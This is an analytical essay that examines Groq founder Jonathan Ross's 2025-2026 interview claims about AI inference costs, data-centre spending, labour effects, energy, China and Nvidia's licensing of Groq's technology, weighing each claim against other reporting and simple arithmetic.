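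But Google was running finished products for an enormous number of people. Ross's ratio did not reflect spending at the leading AI companies when he gave it, because they were still racing to improve their models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. That ratio may move towards Ross's as the products mature.

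### The February interview

Ross returned to 20VC less than three weeks later, on 17 February, to discuss his own business. 20VC's *Jonathan Ross, Founder & CEO @ Groq* (2025) advertises the interview with headings such as "Why NVIDIA Loses Inference" and "Why Most Dollars Into Datacenters Will Be Lost", which are the programme's wording. A summary by the venture capital firm Heartcore, *NVIDIA vs. Groq, Transatlantic Alliance in Danger, Orbex Series D round*, makes Ross sound more moderate.

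He began with the limits of improving models by making them bigger. Companies had already used much of the good text on the internet, and Ross thought that models could get past this by writing their own training data. A model can learn from its own output if it writes many answers and keeps the good ones. If it solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, then ten attempts will include at least one correct solution 89% of the time. A checker picks it out, the model trains on it, and next time it may succeed two times in five. The checker has to be reliable, or the model also trains on its mistakes. DeepSeek had done something similar when it had an early version of R1 write some 600,000 reasoning examples and filtered out the bad ones.

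On Nvidia, Ross said that Groq's LPUs ran models at less than a fifth of the cost of GPUs and with a third of the energy per token. This was a weaker claim than the tenth of the cost he had cited in 2023 and 2024. He also described the LPU as a complement to the GPU, because customers could move inference onto Groq's chips and free the GPUs they already owned for other work. If they do, Nvidia can lose some of the inference market and still sell every chip it makes.

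For the rest of his case, Ross repeated his 2024 argument that Groq could increase supply quickly because its chips didn't need high-bandwidth memory. Heartcore reports that Groq grew from 640 chips at the start of 2024 to 40,000 by the end, well short of the 100,000 Ross had forecast that spring.

Nvidia unexpectedly licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some executives think specialised chips like Groq's are better suited to robots, drones and other systems that need immediate answers. Ross was probably right that GPUs were weak at fast inference, but he underestimated how easily Nvidia could buy the technology to fix it.

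In the February interview, Ross said a startup that would once have hired 100 people could hire 10 and buy compute to do the work of the other 90. He also expected that one of the next breakthroughs would be models becoming trusted decision-makers. This is in tension with Groq's mission of preserving human agency, which he explained that same year as people continuing to make their own important decisions.

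### How most of the money could be lost

It may seem strange that Ross thought $500 billion was too little for data centres in January and was predicting an overbuild in February. According to Heartcore, he expected companies to build too much and then slow down, just as demand for AI took off. Within three or four years electricity would be the real shortage, with data centres needing 240 gigawatts against a current capacity of 15. (The 15 gigawatts can't be all of the world's data centres. The International Energy Agency puts their consumption in 2024 at 415 terawatt-hours, an average of about 47 gigawatts, so Ross or Heartcore probably meant only some of them.)

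The two positions are consistent, and the Jevons argument helps connect them. Suppose the price of compute halves every year, making it about 1,000 times cheaper over ten years. A company buys a chip for $30,000 and rents it out for $15,000 in the first year, $7,500 in the second and $3,750 in the third. However long the chip lasts, the rent never quite adds up to $30,000, and the owner also has to pay for electricity. Total spending on compute can grow a hundredfold as falling prices bring in new customers, but those same falling prices keep people who bought equipment too early from recovering their costs.

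Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, makes a related point in Fortune's 2026 article. Most chips lose their value when better ones come out, whereas railways, to which optimists compare data centres, stayed useful after their first investors had lost everything. The buildings and their power connections should last longer than the chips. Ross's prediction therefore depends heavily on who owns the chips and who owns the buildings, and on who has promised to pay rent and for how long.

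Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive backs Groq, has since singled out companies that build data centres to rent to others, warning in a letter described by Fortune (2025) that they were walking into a trap. He remained very optimistic about AI. Hyperscalers are still increasing their spending in 2026, so it is too early to say whether most of the money is lost.

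## April to December 2025: jobs, energy, China and the move to Nvidia

In January Ross had argued that cheaper compute makes people buy so much more of it that total spending rises. By April 2025 he was saying something similar about human work. He was talking to Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist and investor, on *Pioneers of AI*, the podcast from Masters of Scale. (She recalled seeing him in December at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference, so his panel there probably took place in 2024.)

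El Kaliouby asked who was missing out on compute. Ross said that developers often build a product on the most capable model, find that it costs too much to run for real customers, and then look for a smaller open model. Others can afford GPUs but wait as long as a year for them after paying. He wanted everyone to have equivalent access, and asked her to imagine competing with someone who could call on a thousand PhD students at any moment. Groq therefore gave away small amounts of compute, much as a restaurant lets a customer charge a phone, and billed anyone who needed enough to run a business. The free compute helps a student who wants to try a model, but it does little to close the gap Ross described, because only people with money can get compute on that scale.

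Ross ended by discussing human agency. He was less worried about AI taking jobs than about what happens "when we don't have to work", and he compared society to a child with a trust fund who could sit on a couch all day. He also worried that people would hand even important decisions to AI because deciding is hard. Wide access to AI, his remedy in 2023, doesn't help here because people would be giving up control willingly. Cheap AI on every phone makes that easier.

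### Labour shortages

Ross told el Kaliouby that AI would leave the world short of workers, and he repeated this to Harry Stebbings in September. He thought people would use services more as they improved. An acquaintance who normally never rang support lines had described a wonderful call in which AI did everything except a final check by a person, and said he would ring them if they were all like that. Ross also expected new occupations to appear, as software engineering once did, and Groq was already trying to hire a head of prompt engineering. He thought AI would also make goods so cheap that many people would work fewer days or retire early.

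In the call centre example, the company needs more staff only if the number of calls rises very sharply. If a call takes ten minutes of an employee's time and AI cuts this to one minute of checking, customers have to ring more than ten times as often before the company needs more people. Ross accepted that people would handle a smaller share of each call, but expected the company to spend more on support overall. It could spend more and still employ fewer people if most of the money went on chips.

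His argument about early retirement has a similar gap. Lower prices let people work less if they have savings or a secure income, but they don't do much for someone who has just lost a job. In September, Ross described AI as a way to "add more labor to the economy", according to bigdegenenergy's *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips* (2025), a summary of that interview. Extra labour would normally make a shortage less likely. Ross's argument works only if there is plenty of valuable work that AI can't do, such as the final check on the support call, and AI doesn't learn to do that work too.

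Employment studies from 2026 don't show a shortage of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below their peers' (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026). The Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

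These results also count against the idea that AI has already caused mass unemployment. Ross gave no date for the labor shortages he predicted, so they could still arrive. But the early signs for young workers suggest the opposite, and fit better with his February prediction that startups would hire 10 people where they once would have hired 100.

### July: a low-margin business

Groq opened its first European data centre, in Helsinki, that summer, and Ross gave several interviews around the launch. On 7 July he told CNBC's *Squawk Box Europe* that inference was "very high volume, low margin", as Dataconomy's *AI chip firm Groq expands to Europe* (2025) reports. He made the same argument at the RAISE Summit in Paris and presented low margins as good for customers. The summit's description of the recorded session, *Groq's CEO*, says Groq's output had risen from 10 million to 20 million tokens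 per second in six weeks.

At that rate of 20 million tokens per second, a service running all year would produce about 630 trillion tokens. Groq's cloud business took in just over $40 million in 2025, or about six cents per million tokens. The true average was probably higher, since Groq didn't run at that rate all year and gave some of its output away, but a business with prices near that level needs enormous volume to cover its costs.

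The next day Ross appeared on the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2025), he said the Helsinki site took less than a month because Groq used air cooling and stayed a generation behind on infrastructure, which left fewer new things to debug. He thought countries were coming to Groq mainly because they couldn't get GPUs, and less because of politics. Customers in Saudi Arabia had waited more than a year for GPUs without a delivery date.

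### Why the big companies keep spending

Ross's third 20VC interview came out on 29 September 2025. Stebbings asked whether AI was a bubble, and Ross suggested looking at what the "smart money" was doing. He said Microsoft was keeping some GPUs for its own use because that earned more than renting them out. He compared the market to early oil drilling, with many dry wells and a few gushers, and said about 35 companies took 99% of AI revenue.

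He also thought the hyperscalers had to keep spending. At a Goldman Sachs event in Abu Dhabi, he had asked a room of investors who was completely certain that AI wouldn't replace them within ten years, and nobody raised a hand. *#16 TPU 之父、Groq 創辦人 Jonathan Ross 的 AI 預言*, antonyreading's long Chinese account of the interview, includes this story and likens the spending to an arms race. A company that stops investing risks losing its whole business, so it keeps spending even when the expected return looks poor. This is a good explanation of why spending continues, but it is weak evidence that the spending will be profitable, because companies in an arms race can all act sensibly and still end up worse off.

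Ross had a more direct argument that the demand was real. He would "wager" that if OpenAI had twice the compute for inference, its revenue would almost double within a month, according to Founderboat's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2025). Users were running into limits, and a company with more compute could also improve each answer, for example by generating several and choosing the best. But OpenAI earned most of its money from subscriptions, and a subscriber who hits fewer limits is less likely to cancel but still pays the same $20 a month. The claim fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic earned most of its revenue from customers who pay for what they use.

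Stebbings also raised Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of it on Nvidia's chips. Ross said this was not an infinite loop, because about 40% of the money would go to Nvidia's suppliers. He was right, but if Nvidia kept reinvesting the other 60%, the original $100 billion could pay for $250 billion of purchases (100 + 60 + 36 and so on) before any outside customer paid to use AI. Whether the spending pays off depends on those customers eventually turning up.

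Ross favoured planning to upgrade chips every year instead of every three to five years. TBPN Digest gives the payback period for Groq's own equipment as two to four years, which is slow by his standard. However, Ross pointed out that an owner should keep running an old chip that, for example, brings in $5,000 a year and costs $2,000 to run, even if it will never earn back its purchase price.

Ross had told CNBC earlier in September that demand for compute was "insatiable". In an October television interview about Groq's partnership with IBM, he said supply would stay short for five to ten years. He sounded calmer about shortages in *The Inference Revolution* (2026), a talk at the Sohn investment conference the following May. "Every time a bottleneck gets big enough, people solve it," he said, and he expected this to happen with memory. Both statements can be true if solving one shortage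 exposes another, as when a company gets its chips but has no power to run them.

### Custom chips as a bargaining tool

In July Ross expected hyperscalers and startups to cancel most of their attempts to build their own AI chips, as Google had cancelled two of its three. In September he said that OpenAI and Anthropic would build their own anyway, because "you get control over your own destiny."

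The two predictions are consistent if a chip can be worth building even when it is worse than Nvidia's. Ross said Google, for example, had built 10,000 servers with AMD processors to get a better price from Intel. According to antonyreading, engineers then removed the processors and threw them away. The discount was worth far more than the servers. Ross thought an AI company with its own chip could put similar pressure on Nvidia, which might suddenly "find" GPUs it had said were unavailable.

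But this is harder to apply to supply. Ross said that Nvidia could make 50 million GPU dies a year (a die is the silicon at the centre of a chip) but only 5.5 million finished GPUs, because there wasn't enough high-bandwidth memory. If he is right, a new chip that uses the same memory doesn't increase the total supply of compute. It may still help its owner, which can now negotiate directly with the memory makers, but other companies will get less memory.

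The forecast looks accurate so far. The OpenAI half was fairly safe, since the company already had a chip team when Ross spoke. Two weeks later, it announced a plan with Broadcom to deploy chips of its own design. The Information has since reported that Anthropic was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom chip. Those talks may not produce one, and Ross expected most such projects to fail.

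Ross also predicted that within five years Nvidia would have more than half of the industry's revenue but sell less than half of the chips. Both could easily be true if Nvidia charges more per chip. For example, if it sells 40 chips at $30,000 and its rivals sell 60 at $10,000, Nvidia has two thirds of the revenue. Counting chips also favors rivals such as Groq, which need far more chips to run the same model.

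He added that he would be surprised if Nvidia weren't worth $10 trillion in five years. It was worth about $4.4 trillion at the time, so its value would have to grow by about 18% a year until 2030. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). That makes the forecast look less likely, but Nvidia still has almost four years to reach $10 trillion.

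20VC's episode notes list a "bull case" in which OpenAI and Anthropic become "$5BN companies". This must be a misprint, since Ross called them "highly undervalued" at $500 billion and $180 billion. His confidence in them is a little surprising, because in April he had told el Kaliouby that nobody was seriously building a company purely on the quality of its model any more. He may have thought that the two companies' brands and customers were worth more than their models.

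### China at home and away

After DeepSeek released R1 in January, Ross had talked mostly about how cheaply the company trained its models. In September he stressed that the models were expensive to run. Global Advisors' *The countries that control compute will control AI* (2025) reports his estimate that they cost about ten times as much per token as American models.

The size of that gap depends heavily on which models are compared. Antonyreading mentions GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's small models. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open models, uses about 5 billion. Much of a tenfold difference could therefore come from model size and have little to do with China. Ross had also said in April that DeepSeek's published revenue and margins showed "you can make money" running such models. The cost of running them can also fall.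 At the Sohn conference, Ross's interviewer, the investor John Yetimoglu, said that DeepSeek's V4 had compressed the data a model keeps in memory during a conversation by 90%.

Ross used the estimate to distinguish between a "home game" and an "away game". He thought China was perhaps a few months to a year behind at home, because the state could subsidise AI and build power stations to make up for less efficient chips. China couldn't build power stations for all of its foreign customers, so he put the American lead abroad at two to three years.

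This distinction is useful for companies that sell chips and models together. But anyone can download an open Chinese model and run it on American chips, in which case China gets the influence that comes with a popular model while somebody else supplies the efficient hardware. Groq was doing this, and TBPN Digest describes Ross promoting the results. His engineers had found that Alibaba's Qwen 32B running on LPUs proved mathematical theorems sooner than Claude Opus, although Opus needed fewer attempts.

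Ross's away-game argument is also hard to reconcile with his January criticism of export controls. If better chips give the United States a lead of two or three years, the case for keeping them from Chinese companies is stronger, even if the rules need fixing.

### Power stations and permits

"The countries that control compute will control AI," Ross told Stebbings. "And you cannot have compute without energy." He warned that Europe would end up with a "tourist economy", where people came to see the quaint old buildings, unless it built power stations quickly. He wanted more nuclear power and faster permits. He praised Japan for being slow to decide but quick to act once it had decided. Japan was restarting reactors it had shut down after the Fukushima accident.

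Restarting closed reactors is a better answer to the immediate problem than building new ones. Ross had said in February that electricity would be the real shortage within three or four years, and the two newest reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about a decade to build. A data centre planned in 2025 would go through several generations of chips in that time. Faster permits would help sooner if they also covered power lines, solar farms and gas plants. They also have drawbacks, because the permit process is often the only chance for neighbours to object or a regulator to check for risks.

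A country can also have energy and compute without controlling either very securely. Antonyreading cites OpenAI's figures that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year and the United States only 51. But China still depends on others for the best chips. Saudi Arabia has plenty of energy and almost 20,000 of Groq's chips, but would have to come back to an American company for more.

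### The Nvidia deal

*After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on Christmas Eve 2025 Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff, including Ross. The price was almost three times Groq's valuation in September. The deal gave Nvidia much of what it would have got by buying Groq, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia about it. A shareholder lawsuit followed in October 2026.

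Ross, by then Nvidia's chief software architect, told the story to the podcaster David Senra in *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026). Groq had been making GPUs and LPUs work together, and asked Nvidia to sell it about 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw the results and suggested offering the combination to all of Nvidia's customers. The money arrived about three weeks after they first discussed the idea on a call.

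Ross compared the two chips to long-distance lorries and delivery vans, and said that a logistics company obviously wants both. In April 2025, when customers asked whether they should stop buying GPUs, he had told them to get every one they could, mainly for training. Now he wanted GPUs for inference as well. Generating a token involves many separate calculations. The GPU handles those limited by arithmetic, and the LPU handles those limited by how fast the chip can read its memory.

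The test by Usami and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a combination could achieve. With a prompt of 1,600 tokens and an answer of 500, their GPU would take about 0.1 seconds to read the prompt and 6.5 seconds to write the answer. The Groq system would take about 4 seconds to read and 1.5 to write. If the GPU did the reading and the LPUs did the writing, the whole job would take about 1.6 seconds, plus the time needed to move data between them. (Ross described a finer division, within each token, so this is only an illustration.)

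### Speed when nobody is waiting

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, objected in May 2026 that speed matters less when no human is waiting. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 steps in order and writes 500 tokens for each. This takes about an hour and three quarters at the GPU's 80 tokens per second, and 25 minutes at the Groq system's 330. If the agent works overnight, its owner has the result by morning either way and may as well pay for the cheaper system.

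Stebbings had put a simpler version of this to Ross in September, saying he could just make a coffee while the AI worked. Ross replied that the consumer goods with the highest margins, such as cigarettes and soft drinks, are the ones that act on the body fastest. This may well explain why people return to a fast app, but it doesn't apply to an agent that works unattended. The comparison was also odd for someone whose mission was to preserve human agency, since cigarettes are profitable largely because smokers find it hard to stop.

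Ross gave Senra a better answer in July 2026. He said that agents increasingly call on other agents, and that an AI that produces tokens quickly spends its time "just sitting there waiting" for the others. Waiting is much less of a problem for a computer than for a person, though, because the computer's owner can give it another job in the meantime.

Speed is harder to replace when each step depends on the one before. Ross had told el Kaliouby that one person who revises an essay ten times will probably do better than the best of ten people who each write a single draft without a delete key. If AI works the same way, many slow agents running in parallel won't match one fast agent that keeps improving its work, at least when there is a deadline. A programmer waiting for a fix would pay for the extra speed, and a researcher whose next experiment depends on the last one might too. Thompson's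 objection still applies to work that isn't urgent.
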